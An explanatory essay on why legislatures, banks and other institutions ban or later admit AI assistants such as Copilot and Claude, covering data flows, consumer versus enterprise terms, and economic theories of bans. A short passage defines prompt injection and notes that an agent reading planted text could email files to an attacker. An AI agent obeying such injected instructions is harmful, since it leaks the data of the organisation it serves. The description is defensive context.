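# Institutional bans on AI assistants: what they show about trustworthiness and what evidence could lift them

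## What counts as a ban on an AI assistant

In March 2024 the US House of Representatives barred its staff from using Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, and began removing it from every House Windows device. The House's Office of Cybersecurity thought Copilot might leak House data to cloud services the House had not approved, according to Axios' *Congress bans staff use of Microsoft's AI Copilot*.

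A city council thinking of buying Copilot could interpret the US House's ban on it in several ways. The product might be unsafe, the House might not have finished checking it, or a legislature's files might need more protection than a council's. The problem might also be limited to one version. The House rule applied to the commercial product, and within days officials were planning to review a government edition, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Microsoft Gets Path to Return Copilot to US House Staffers* (2024). The council would act differently on each interpretation, and it cannot tell from the ban alone which is correct.

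Legislatures, banks, militaries and government departments have issued many bans on AI assistants since 2023, and many of these institutions have later allowed the assistants. This raises the questions of why institutions impose bans, whether the bans follow measured risks, and what evidence could justify lifting one.

### How wide a ban can be

An institutional ban is an organisation's rule against its staff, contractors or devices using an AI product. It may prohibit all use or only use involving certain versions, data, users or places. The product is usually an AI assistant, which answers requests and works on documents, email or code using a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate more text. Some recent bans concern AI agents, which are assistants that can also act through other software, for example by sending messages, running code or making payments.

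Many of these rules leave some use open, and institutions draw the line in different places:

- By product: in June 2026 Microsoft temporarily barred its own employees from Claude Fable 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, because of Anthropic's rules on keeping data, as Okemwa reported in *Microsoft blocks Claude Fable 5 for employees* (2026).
- By version: in June 2023 the House had banned the free version of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, while allowing limited use of the paid one, Axios noted.
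- By type of data: PwC Australia let its staff open ChatGPT in 2023, and even encouraged them to experiment, but prohibited them from sharing firm or client data with it. The example comes from Fortune's *Apple, Goldman Sachs, and Samsung among growing list of companies banning employees*.
- By group of staff: Goldman Sachs is taking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, away from bankers and traders and leaving it to engineers, according to State of AI's *Goldman Sachs Is Pulling Claude Code From Its Bankers and Traders* (2026).
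- By device: in February 2026 the European Parliament disabled the built-in AI features, such as writing assistants, on the work devices of members and staff, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026).
- By country: JPMorganChase blocked Claude for its Hong Kong staff in June 2026, two months after Goldman Sachs had made a similar move, as Crosman reported in *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude* (2026).

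The scope of a rule limits what an outsider can infer from it. Claude is the same model in Hong Kong as elsewhere, so a rule that applies only there probably has little to do with how the model behaves. Goldman's engineers keep Claude Code, so the bank evidently still thinks it fit for some people's work. PwC Australia's rule, which Fortune did not count as an outright ban, would make sense for almost any external website.

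### The path of a request

Most of the stated worries concern data. Microsoft's *Privacy and protections* describes where data go in Copilot Chat, the chat tool in its Microsoft 365 office software. In one of Microsoft's examples, an employee types that the firm is considering buying a company called Fabrikam and asks for a summary of Fabrikam's finances.

1. The text travels from the employee's screen to Microsoft's servers, where a coordinating program receives it and runs safety checks.
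2. If web search is on, Copilot derives short queries from the text, here "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials", and sends them to Microsoft's search engine, Bing.
3. Copilot passes the request, with whatever the search found, to a language model, which writes a reply.
4. Copilot stores both request and reply in the employer's own section of Microsoft's mail system, so that auditors and lawyers can find them later.
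5. After further safety checks, the reply appears on the employee's screen.

In one sense the organisation gives up control at the first step, because its words then sit on another company's computers and it relies on a contract to protect them. Microsoft's business contract covers what happens inside what it calls the service boundary, but Copilot's web searches go to Bing, which is outside it. Microsoft removes the names of the user and the employer from these queries, and it does not send the whole request unless the request is very short. Some content can still get out. In another of Microsoft's examples, an employee uploads an internal strategy paper, and Copilot puts the paper's main theme, "clean energy policy", into the search query. Administrators can switch web search off.

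The fuller product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, also draws on the emails, chats and files that the employee has permission to open. Microsoft designed it to respect those permissions, so it protects information about as well as the employer's own settings do. If someone has shared a salary file too widely, Copilot may show it to a colleague who would not have looked for it. Data can also leave through plugins, which connect Copilot to other companies' services, where the plugin maker's terms apply. Agents need such connections to do their work. In July 2026, Anthropic revised its consumer privacy policy to describe what it shares with another company when a user connects that company's service to Claude (*Updates to our Privacy Policy*).

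The model at step three may also run on another company's machines. Microsoft has made Anthropic a subprocessor, which means Anthropic handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf, and has turned on Anthropic's models by default for most commercial customers outside Europe. It did much the same with OpenAI in July 2026. According to Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), the setting was off on 9 July and would turn on for eligible customers on 24 July unless an administrator objected. Copilot had used OpenAI's models for years, but by default they ran on Microsoft's infrastructure. As Berry notes in *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile* (2026), requests can now go to OpenAI's own infrastructure. If an organisation reviewed Copilot in June and did nothing in July, its data could therefore have been going there by August.

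Neither company's models are available through this arrangement in Microsoft's government clouds. Microsoft says Anthropic's models are unavailable there because they are not yet certified under FedRAMP, the US government's programme for reviewing cloud services. Such programmes lead to an authorisation, which is an official decision, made after a security review, that a product may handle a given class of data.

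Data leakage is the movement of an organisation's information to people or systems not authorised to hold it, even if no outsider reads it. In autumn 2025, staff of the Dutch municipality of Eindhoven uploaded residents' personal data to public AI websites, including ChatGPT. The council reported this to the data protection authority and banned staff from using such sites the same day (Illingworth, *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?*, 2026). The uploads were a leak because the council had no authority over the systems that received the files.

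Prompt injection is text placed in material an assistant reads, such as a web page or an email, and written so that the assistant treats it as an instruction. If the assistant only answers questions, the likely result is a bad answer, but an agent that can send email might email files to the attacker.

### Consumer and enterprise contracts

If Eindhoven's staff had uploaded the same files through a business account, a different contract would have applied. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that shared content helps make its models more accurate, and OpenAI may train on what individuals enter unless they opt out. Someone asking for a recipe may not mind, but a bank or a hospital owes confidentiality to its own customers, often by law, and has reason to refuse such terms, so suppliers offer it different ones. Under those terms, the supplier is usually what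 European privacy law calls a data processor, which handles data on the customer's instructions and not for its own purposes. Microsoft accepts that role for requests and replies in the business versions of Copilot, but for Bing queries it remains an independent controller, which decides for itself, within the law, how to handle them.

The two kinds of contract also put different people in charge. On a personal ChatGPT plan, training is on unless the employee turns it off, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. The employer can't control that setting, and may not know the account exists if staff use AI tools without approval (shadow AI). On an enterprise plan, administrators set the rules for everyone.

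This does not always shorten the time that the supplier keeps data. OpenAI says the shortest period a ChatGPT Enterprise customer can set is 90 days, whereas a chat deleted on a personal plan is normally gone within 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Customers who want nothing kept need a further arrangement, zero data retention, which OpenAI describes in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It applies to the API, the interface through which a customer's own software calls the model. The table compares these terms with Anthropic's, which come from *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) and *Covered Models*.

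| Plan | Does the supplier train on the content? | How long does the supplier keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Not by default | Until the user deletes it, or for a period the customer sets (at least 90 days) |
| OpenAI's API with zero data retention | Not by default | Only while processing the request, except for images flagged as possible child abuse material |
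| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Only if the user allows it | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days |
| Claude Fable 5.2 for businesses | Not without explicit permission | At least 30 days, with a temporary zero-retention option for eligible customers |

Legal duties can override these periods. In 2025, during a lawsuit by The New York Times, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, and the obligation lasted until 26 September. The order covered the personal plans and ChatGPT Team, a plan for businesses. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order did not affect Enterprise customers, whom the court excluded, or zero-retention customers, whose chats OpenAI did not store. A council with a business plan could therefore have been affected or not, depending on which plan it had bought.

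In June 2026 the gap between consumer and enterprise terms narrowed. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic began to keep business customers' requests and replies for at least 30 days. Anthropic argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that serious misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each request by itself will miss it. Microsoft banned its own staff from using the model because of the retention rule, although Anthropic lists Microsoft's cloud among the places where customers can get it. In August OpenAI previewed a way to look for misuse across requests without keeping business customers' data, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's policy. In September Anthropic responded with an option for customers to hold the logs in their own cloud accounts.

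Nearly all of these facts about suppliers' servers come from the suppliers. An institution that wants more than their word looks for assurance, which is evidence, checked by someone other than the user, that a product or supplier meets stated requirements. For example, OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists the security standards the company follows and reports regular audits by independent third parties.

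### Trust and trustworthiness

An institution that bans an assistant declines to rely on it, which is a separate matter from whether the assistant deserves reliance. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the first, whether or not the first can monitor or control the other. Trust is thus a state of the party that relies, while trustworthiness is a quality of the party relied on. The paper divides perceived trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity.

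Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a firm may trust an analyst with its figures but not with its most important client. Benevolence is how much the trusted party seems to wish the truster well, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means that the trusted party appears to follow principles the truster finds acceptable.

Mayer and colleagues were writing about people, and their definition covers only parties that seem to act of their own will, so it fits software loosely. The natural way to apply it is to look for ability mainly in the product, and for benevolence and integrity in the supplier. Ability includes whether Copilot keeps one employee's files from another and ignores injected instructions. Benevolence is whether the supplier looks after its customers' interests even when it would like their data for itself. Integrity is whether the supplier keeps to its published terms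 and whether those terms are acceptable. Microsoft could have fully believed Anthropic's 30-day policy and still have barred Fable 5, because it objected to the policy itself.

Each of the three is a matter of degree, and ability in particular depends on the task. An assistant may be trustworthy enough to draft a press release but not to summarise a sealed investigation, so trustworthiness always depends on the use.

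Mayer and colleagues' model also holds that parties differ in their propensity to trust, a general readiness that exists before they know anything about the other side. A cautious institution and a relaxed one can therefore see the same evidence about a product and decide differently. An institution may also lack information. The European Parliament's IT department could not guarantee the security of data uploaded to AI companies' servers and was still working out how much data those companies received, according to Cyber Daily's *EU Parliament prohibits AI features on lawmaker devices to mitigate cyber risk* (2026). Its answer reflected what it knew at the time, and it would have said the same of a perfectly secure product that nobody had checked yet.

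Lifting a ban doesn't necessarily show greater trust either. Mayer and colleagues point out that people can cooperate without trust when outside controls leave them with little to lose. A bank that holds Claude's logs in its own cloud, under its own encryption keys, has less need to trust Anthropic, so it may lift its ban on Claude even if its opinion of the company hasn't improved.

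## Theory: how far a ban should change an observer's opinion

A city council that hears of the House's ban on Copilot already has some opinion of the product. How much the ban should change that opinion depends on how much more often institutions ban unsafe products than safe ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the change.

Suppose, for illustration, that the council thinks there is a 30% chance that the product is unsafe for the council's intended use. Suppose also that institutions ban 90% of unsafe products and, out of caution, 70% of the safe ones they haven't checked. Out of 1,000 such products, 300 are unsafe, and institutions ban 270 of those. They also ban 490 of the 700 safe ones. About 36% of the 760 banned products are therefore unsafe, so the ban should raise the council's estimate from 30% to about 36%.

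The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false, here 90% divided by 70%, or about 1.3. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the product is unsafe by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 would not change the council's opinion.

A ban is much stronger evidence when the institution allows rival products. Suppose such an institution bans an unsafe product 60% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 6, and the council's estimate that the product is unsafe rises from 30% to 72%. This institution misses more unsafe products than the cautious ones do, but its bans are more informative because it rarely bans safe products.

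Decisions to allow a product are evidence too. Institutions that ban at the cautious rates admit only 30 of the 300 unsafe products and 210 of the 700 safe ones, so an admission should lower the council's estimate of the chance that a product is unsafe from 30% to 12.5%. A ban at the same rates changes the estimate much less. This calculation assumes that someone decided to admit the product and didn't merely overlook it.

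The number of bans matters only if the institutions decided separately. Ten independent bans at the cautious rates would raise the council's estimate from 30% to 84%. If nine of the ten copied the first, the estimate should stay at the 36% it reached after the first ban.

### When a ban pays for the institution

A sensible institution can ban a product that is probably safe, so the 70% rate for safe products need not reflect carelessness. For example, an institution might gain $600,000 a year from an assistant but stand to lose $5 million in a serious leak (again, illustrative figures). If everyone obeys the ban, the institution gives up the $600,000 and avoids the risk. The ban saves money on average if the yearly chance of a leak is above 12%, because 12% of $5 million is $600,000.

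Now suppose that an unsafe product has a 35% yearly chance of a serious leak and a safe one 5%. An institution that thinks the product is 30% likely to be unsafe faces a 14% chance of a leak, so it should ban the product even though it believes the product is probably safe. The threshold is lower for institutions with more to lose. One that would lose $50 million from the same leak should ban any product with a yearly chance above 1.2%, so a council with less to lose shouldn't simply copy that decision.

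Some staff may ignore the ban and carry on with personal accounts. Suppose half the use continues in this way, keeps its share of the benefit, and is 1.5 times as risky as approved use. The ban then costs the institution only $300,000 in lost benefit, but it removes only a quarter of the risk, because the remaining half of the use carries three-quarters of the original risk. The threshold doubles to 24%. In general, if a share *s* of the use continues at *r* times the risk, the ban pays when

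yearly chance of a leak > (1 − *s*) × benefit ÷ ((1 − *s* × *r*) × loss).

The result depends heavily on *r*. If unapproved use is no riskier than approved use, the threshold stays at 12%, because continued use reduces the ban's benefits and drawbacks by the same proportion. If unapproved use is twice as risky and half of the earlier use continues despite the ban, the ban removes no risk and isn't worthwhile at any level of danger.

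### Waiting for information

An institution may also ban a product it expects to benefit from, because it will know more in a few months. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) built a theory of investment around this option value of waiting for better information. Pindyck (1990) gives an example in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now, but next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal chances. At 10% interest, building the factory today is worth $300 after costs. Waiting a year, and building only if the price rises, is worth $386. The firm should therefore wait, even though building today would be profitable.

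The same reasoning applies to an assistant. Suppose the leak chances are again 35% and 5%, and an institution thinks the product is only 20% likely to be unsafe. Allowing it is worth an expected $50,000 a year. If a three-month review would settle whether the product is safe, the institution could instead ban it during the review and allow it for the other nine months if it passes. That is worth an expected $210,000 in the first year, mostly because the institution avoids being stuck with an unsafe product. An outsider would therefore see a ban even though the institution thinks the product is 80% likely to be safe.

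Pindyck notes that waiting has this value only if the decision can be delayed and is hard to reverse. Cancelling a software subscription is easier than reversing an investment in a factory. If the institution in the example could withdraw the assistant at no cost, allowing it during the review would be slightly better, at $222,500. A ban during the review is better if withdrawal would cost more than about $62,500, for example because staff have rebuilt their work around the tool. A leak is even harder to reverse, because nobody can be sure of getting the files back.

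The theory does not support an indefinite ban with no review under way, because the institution gains nothing by waiting for information that nobody is gathering.

### Blame avoidance

The official who decides on a ban may not weigh the harms and benefits of an assistant as the institution would. The head of security could lose their job over a leak, but few people will blame them for the hours staff lose without the assistant. Political scientists such as Christopher Hood study such behaviour as blame avoidance. If the head of security feels the whole $5 million loss but only a third of the $600,000 benefit, they will want a ban whenever the yearly risk exceeds 4%. They would then ban products with a risk between 4% and 12%, protecting themselves at the institution's expense.

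Concern for reputation can also lead managers to copy each other. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) cites a model by Scharfstein and Stein in which a manager imitates an earlier one to look more able. An official who bans what everyone else has banned is unlikely to look foolish. But once most rivals have allowed an assistant, the official may fear blame for falling behind and lift the ban without learning anything new about the product.

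### Copying earlier movers

Bikhchandani and colleagues show that copying can spread even among people who don't care about their reputations. They define an informational cascade as a situation in which a person's best choice is to copy those who acted earlier, whatever that person's own information suggests. One of their examples is a journal referee who can't judge a paper perfectly and learns that another journal has rejected it. The referee should lean towards rejection, and a referee at a third journal, who knows of both rejections, should lean further.

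Their basic model has people deciding one after another, each with a private indication of whether adopting something is worthwhile. Applied to institutions reviewing an assistant, it works like this:

1. The first institution reviews the product and follows its own result. Say the result is bad, so it bans.
2. The second sees the ban but not the review behind it. If its own review is also bad, it bans. If its review is good, the evidence balances and it might as well toss a coin.
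3. If the second has banned as well, the third sees two bans. These outweigh a single good review, so it bans whatever its own review found.
4. The fourth institution realises that the third would have banned in any case and learns nothing from its decision. It is in the same position as the third, so it bans too, and so does everyone after it.

A council that counts thirty such bans has evidence from at most two reviews. The early reviews can also be wrong. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that if each review is right 75% of the time, and good and bad products are equally common, the group settles on the right decision about 81% of the time. A product that deserved admission would have a nearly one-in-five chance of facing an endless run of bans.

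Such a run is easy to break because it is based on so little information. Public evidence slightly weaker than one institution's private review can make the next institution consult its own findings again. In the model, an average of one piece of public evidence per 1,000 decisions raises the chance of ending up with the right decision from 81% to 86%. An average of ten pieces raises it to 98%.

The model assumes that institutions see each other's decisions but not the reasons for them. If they published their reviews, a long enough series of favorable ones would end the bans. The model also assumes that all institutions stand to gain or lose the same amounts, which is hardly true of a bank and a parliament.

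Institutions may also copy each other for reasons that have little to do with information. *The iron cage revisited institutional isomorphism and collective rationality in organizational fields* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000; first published in 1983) describes three processes that make organisations in the same field more alike. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others on whom an organisation depends. Mimetic pressure is the tendency to imitate others when unsure what to do. Normative pressure comes from the professions, since security officers with similar training tend to choose similar rules. Tingling and Parent apply the idea to technology and argue that organisations may choose it by imitating others rather than evaluating it themselves.

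This kind of conformity should last longer than a cascade. As Bikhchandani and colleagues point out, uniformity that rests on sanctions or a wish to conform gets stronger as more people join. A cascade stays about as fragile after a thousand imitators as after three. If a little public evidence about an assistant doesn't change a group of similar bans, conformity explains them better than a cascade does.

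### Buyers who cannot tell good products from bad

A careful supplier's assistant may face a ban because buyers can't distinguish it from a careless supplier's. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a used-car market in which owners know the quality of their cars and buyers don't. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at less than 1 will sell. The average car on offer is then worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. A lower price drives away more of the better cars, so the average car on offer is still worth only three-quarters of its price to a buyer. No cars are sold, although every sale could have left both sides better off.

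An institution in this position judges each assistant by the average for its kind, and bans them all if that average is too risky. From a ban, an observer can infer that the institution considers the average too risky, but not much about any one product. Suppliers also have less reason to improve. Akerlof observes that in such markets the reward for good quality goes mainly to the whole group of sellers rather than to the individual seller.

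The argument works only if the supplier knows more than the buyer. This is plausible for data handling, since a supplier knows where it stores requests and who can read them. It is less plausible for prompt injection, because the supplier may not know how its assistant will respond to an untried attack either. Akerlof finds that trade goes ahead when buyers and sellers have the same uncertain estimate of quality. The lemons problem should therefore explain bans over data handling better than bans over what a model might do.

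Akerlof also lists ways that markets reduce the problem. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller. A brand name lets buyers retaliate by no longer buying the company's other products. Licences and certificates let a third party vouch for quality. For an AI assistant, the equivalents would be a supplier that agrees to cover losses from leaks, a supplier with a large existing business to lose, and an official authorisation.

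### Signals and cues

A certificate helps only if it costs less to earn for those who have the quality it is meant to show. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out this condition for education. In its example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, and the employer can't tell which is which. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would net 0.5 by getting the education, and so does better to take the wage of 1. A more productive worker would net 1.25, and so does better to study. The employer can then tell the two groups apart by their education, even if it teaches them nothing. If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

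By this test, a demanding security audit is informative about a supplier if secure suppliers can pass it more cheaply than insecure ones, whereas a badge that every supplier can buy at the same price is uninformative.

A ban differs from both because the institution usually wants to stop its staff from using the product, not to tell outsiders anything. Biologists distinguish signals, which exist because of their effect on those who receive them, from cues, which are informative by accident, as a deer's limp is to a wolf. Most bans are cues, although a government in a dispute with a supplier may well intend its ban as a message. An institution has little reason to fake a cue, which makes a ban more believable than a press release. But nobody makes sure that the ban gives outsiders an accurate impression, and the institution may never correct a misleading one.

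Spence's point about costs still helps in interpreting a cue. An institution loses little by banning an assistant that hardly anyone uses, whether or not the product is safe, so the council learns little from the ban. The council can learn more when an institution withdraws a tool its staff rely on, because the institution gives up something valuable and would probably want a good reason first.

### The case for taking bans seriously

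Even so, ignoring a ban would be unsafe. Security offices may have information that outsiders lack, such as confidential incident reports, the results of their own attack tests, or a supplier's answers to awkward questions. Their institutions also bear the loss if they are wrong, unlike a journalist or rival supplier who criticises the product. Bikhchandani and colleagues think it plausible that the best-informed tend to decide first, since they have least to gain by waiting for others. An early ban by an institution with a strong security team may therefore deserve more weight than all the later bans combined.

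Even weak evidence can change a close decision. With the earlier figures for benefits and leaks, the council should ban the assistant once it thinks the chance that it is unsafe is more than about 23%. If the council starts at 20% and learns that a cautious institution has banned the assistant, it should raise its estimate to about 24%, just enough to reverse its decision.

However, the private information may concern the institution rather than the product. A security office that knows its own file permissions are badly managed has a strong reason to ban an assistant that searches those files. Another institution with better-managed permissions could reasonably allow the same assistant.

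### What each explanation predicts

These explanations have different consequences for the scope of bans, their timing and the events that end them.

| Explanation | What the bans should look like | What should end them |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for information | Temporary, with a review under way | The review's findings, if they are good |
| Blame avoidance | Sudden, soon after bad publicity or other institutions' bans | Someone else taking responsibility, or rivals admitting the product |
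| Informational cascade | A run of similar bans, with little sign of separate reviews | A small amount of public evidence |
| Pressure to conform | Similar rules among institutions with the same regulator or profession | A change in what the regulator or profession expects |
| Buyers unable to tell good from bad | Wide, covering good and bad suppliers alike | Guarantees, or certificates for particular products |
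| Private information about the product | Narrow, with rivals still allowed | A fix for the specific fault |

Some of the predictions overlap. An official authorisation could end a ban because it supplied the missing information, because it protected an official from blame, or because it set one product apart from the rest. How the institution uses the authorisation can help to distinguish these explanations. If it was waiting for information, it should read the findings and may still refuse the product. An official who mainly fears blame should be satisfied with the certificate alone, even if the review never tested the risk the ban was meant to address.

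## What legislatures said when they banned and later admitted AI assistants

Journalists have obtained messages about AI assistants that the US House, the US Senate and the European Parliament sent to their staff. The House banned Copilot in March 2024 and announced its purchase eighteen months later.

### The House bans Copilot, then buys it

Catherine Szpindor, then the House's Chief Administrative Officer, announced the ban in an email to congressional offices. Axios obtained the email, and Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Copilot Use Banned in House Amid AI Data Concerns* (2024) confirmed it. Szpindor called Copilot "unauthorized for House use" and cited the Office of Cybersecurity's concern about unapproved cloud services. In the passages Axios quoted, she did not mention an actual leak, a test result or a bad answer.

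The House banned Copilot but still allowed the paid version of ChatGPT, and a ban is stronger evidence against a product when its rivals are allowed. But the House was cautious about ChatGPT too, and the two products came into contact with House data in different ways. Staff had to open ChatGPT and type something into it, whereas the paid versions of Copilot worked inside Word and Outlook, alongside people's documents and email. The cybersecurity office could therefore have worried more about Copilot even if it thought Microsoft was at least as careful as OpenAI.

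The House kept studying Copilot after banning it. The Committee on House Administration (2024), which oversees the chamber's operations, reported that Szpindor's office had begun testing Office 365 Copilot by the end of September, six months after the ban. The test ran in Microsoft's commercial cloud, although in March the office had talked about evaluating a government version.

That September the House also announced an AI policy, and Szpindor's office set up a procedure for new requests. After intake, security staff review the proposed use, senior staff discuss it, and the committee receives a recommendation. According to NOTUS, officials cleared ChatGPT Pro for congressional devices in September while they were still considering Copilot.

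In September 2025 Speaker Mike Johnson announced that the House would adopt Copilot after all. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* described a chatbot for members and staff, and the fuller Microsoft 365 Copilot for a limited number of people in each office. The House would have up to 6,000 licences for a year. Technical staff had been testing the products since June.

The announcement promised "heightened legal and data protections". FedScoop's *House staffers will have access to Microsoft Copilot this fall* (2025) reported that Szpindor's office also told staff about the work behind the decision. Over more than two years, a working group had tried out ChatGPT with dozens of House offices, and officials had reviewed Copilot, Gemini and several other tools.

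Security was probably not the only consideration. AI companies were offering their services to the government for $1, and Johnson's office was discussing that price as part of the Microsoft agreement. Johnson also presented the purchase as proof that the House was serious about winning "the AI race". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) cites a person familiar with House operations who argues that Congress can't oversee the executive branch effectively unless it keeps pace with it. These may be good reasons to buy an assistant, but they apply whether or not the product is secure. The more they influenced the decision, the weaker it is as evidence of Copilot's security.

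### How the pilot ended

Late in 2025, the House Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation heard that 150 members' offices had Copilot licences and that every office could have them from January. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that by August 2026 staff were using roughly half of the 6,000 licences and officials had extended the deal. The extension suggests that officials noticed no problems they thought serious, but it is weak evidence about leaks, which an institution may not detect.

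House staff may now use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as well as Copilot for official work. The House AI Center also released a secure chatbot to all House staff in June 2026, after a pilot that the Office of the Chief Administrative Officer's *Semiannual Report* (2026) calls successful. The office did not say what standard it used for success. It also did not name the chatbot, so this may or may not be the Copilot pilot.

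It is less clear what House staff may put into these tools. In December 2025 the Committee on House Administration wrote that staff could use Copilot with sensitive House data because it was "a House-authorized cloud service" (*Update on Closed Select Committee Recommendations and New Modernization Initiatives*). But The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that current guidance forbids staff to put sensitive material, such as constituents' information, into a chatbot. Both accounts could be right if the stricter rule applies only to constituents' information or only to chatbots other than Copilot.

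Many staff don't know the rules. One aide told the newspaper that he had loaded years of text messages and all his phone contacts into a personal Claude account and wasn't sure what the rules permitted. Good data protections in an approved product do little for information that staff put elsewhere. Nobody the reporters asked knew of a case in which the House or Senate had formally disciplined anyone for breaking the rules.

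In July 2026 the chair of the modernization subcommittee requested money for Mia, an AI agent that would connect to data sources throughout the House (Committee on House Administration, *Chairwoman Bice Requests Funding for House AI Agent*, 2026). Just over two years earlier, the House had blocked an assistant because of where it might send House data.

### Whether the House admitted the product it had banned

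The House banned the commercial version of the Copilot application. It later bought Microsoft 365 Copilot and a chat tool under a contract with extra protections. By then, Microsoft had had eighteen months to change the software. In that sense, the House never reversed its decision on the original product.

The public accounts of the purchase leave out which of Microsoft's clouds handles House data. The House could have answered Szpindor's objection by having Microsoft keep the data in a different cloud, or by examining and approving the original one. The committee's phrase "House-authorized cloud service" fits both, so an outsider cannot tell which it did.

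If House data moved to a government cloud, the commercial version that a city council is considering may still be unsuitable for work like the House's. If the House instead approved the commercial cloud, the original problem was largely that nobody had finished checking it, and the council can discount the ban. The 2024 test in the commercial cloud makes the second case a serious possibility but doesn't prove it.

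The security review might settle the question, but the House has not published it. The public record consists mostly of procedural steps and some totals. In the first half of 2026, the Office of the Chief Administrative Officer processed 26 requests for new cloud products, and its AI Center supported recommendations for 15 AI services. The office rated 90% of the approved cloud and AI products as moderate risk and 1% as high risk. It did not publish Copilot's rating or the number of products it rejected. The committee's 2024 report marks the office's inventory of AI uses "for internal use only", although the Library of Congress, the Government Publishing Office and the House Clerk put theirs online.

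Suppliers have filled some of the gap with advertising. BoodleBox's *Secure, Collaborative AI Approved for Congressional Staff* says that the House's Chief Administrative Officer has approved the company's product. That may well be true, but customers have no public list to check it against.

Outsiders also can't assume that an unapproved product has failed a review. Wilson (2026), in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, told a House subcommittee that every submission goes through the same assessment, however low its risk. She said that authorisation can easily take more than a year and that some applicants never receive a formal answer. Wilson used to work for the committee that oversees this process, and now works for the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff to use AI. She was asking for money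 to speed up the reviews, so she had a reason to stress the delays. But if she is even roughly right, many unapproved products are still waiting for a decision, and outsiders can learn almost nothing about them from their lack of approval.

### The Senate's three approvals

Unlike the House, the Senate never banned AI assistants and then reversed the ban. In 2023 it allowed ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing chat, but only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. Wilson told FedScoop that the Senate created two tiers of approval in October 2025, one for non-sensitive data and one for official Senate data. In March 2026 ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot became the first tools approved for official Senate data.

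The decision came from the chief information officer in the office of the Sergeant at Arms, which runs the Senate's computers and security. 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot* reproduces the full text. The officer gave several grounds for approving Copilot Chat:

- It runs in Microsoft's government cloud, and data that staff share with it stay in the government version of Microsoft 365.
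- The controls that protect other Senate data protect these data too.
- It meets federal and Senate cybersecurity requirements.
- It sees only what staff put into a request, and does not search drives, email or Teams chats on its own.

The last ground, design, makes the Senate's decision narrower than the House's. The Senate approved Copilot Chat, which cannot search staff files. The House gave some staff the fuller Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can draw on their email and files. Badly set file permissions are a much bigger problem with the fuller version, so the Senate's approval gives a council little reason to buy it.

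The third ground depends on the Senate's AI policy and approval criteria, which the Senate has not published. The Sergeant at Arms did not respond when FedScoop asked how the approval process worked. The grounds apply only to Copilot. The officer approved Gemini and ChatGPT Enterprise in the same memo without giving a reason, noting only that staff would need a Senate licence to use them.

The memo does not mention Claude, but that is poor evidence of a fault in Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Senate's Wyden Pledges Battle Over Pentagon Ban on Anthropic* (2026) reported that President Trump had barred Anthropic from all government business during a dispute between the company and the Pentagon, days before the memo came out. The Senate may have left Claude out because of the dispute, because it hadn't finished a review, or because Anthropic hadn't asked for one. House staff could already use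 Claude at the time, according to The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*, and they still could in August.

Chen (2026) reports in *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned* that the three approved tools were still the only ones in September. Chen also reports that Senate policy bars AI agents such as Claude Code because it prohibits tools that can access internal drives and email on their own. The memo contains no such rule, although its description of what Copilot Chat cannot do is very similar. The Senate's unpublished policy may contain one, but without seeing it, an outsider can't tell whether the Senate has banned agents or just hasn't approved any.

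### The European Parliament's unfinished assessment

The European Parliament's technical support desk announced the restriction on built-in AI features by email in February 2026. The desk wrote that some of these features send data off the device for tasks the device could do itself, according to POLITICO's *EU Parliament blocks AI tools over cyber, privacy fears*. It thought it safer to keep the features off while the full extent of the sharing was "still being assessed". Parliament's cybersecurity and data protection teams had recommended the decision, according to CADE's *European Parliament disables AI features on lawmakers' tablets over data security concerns*.

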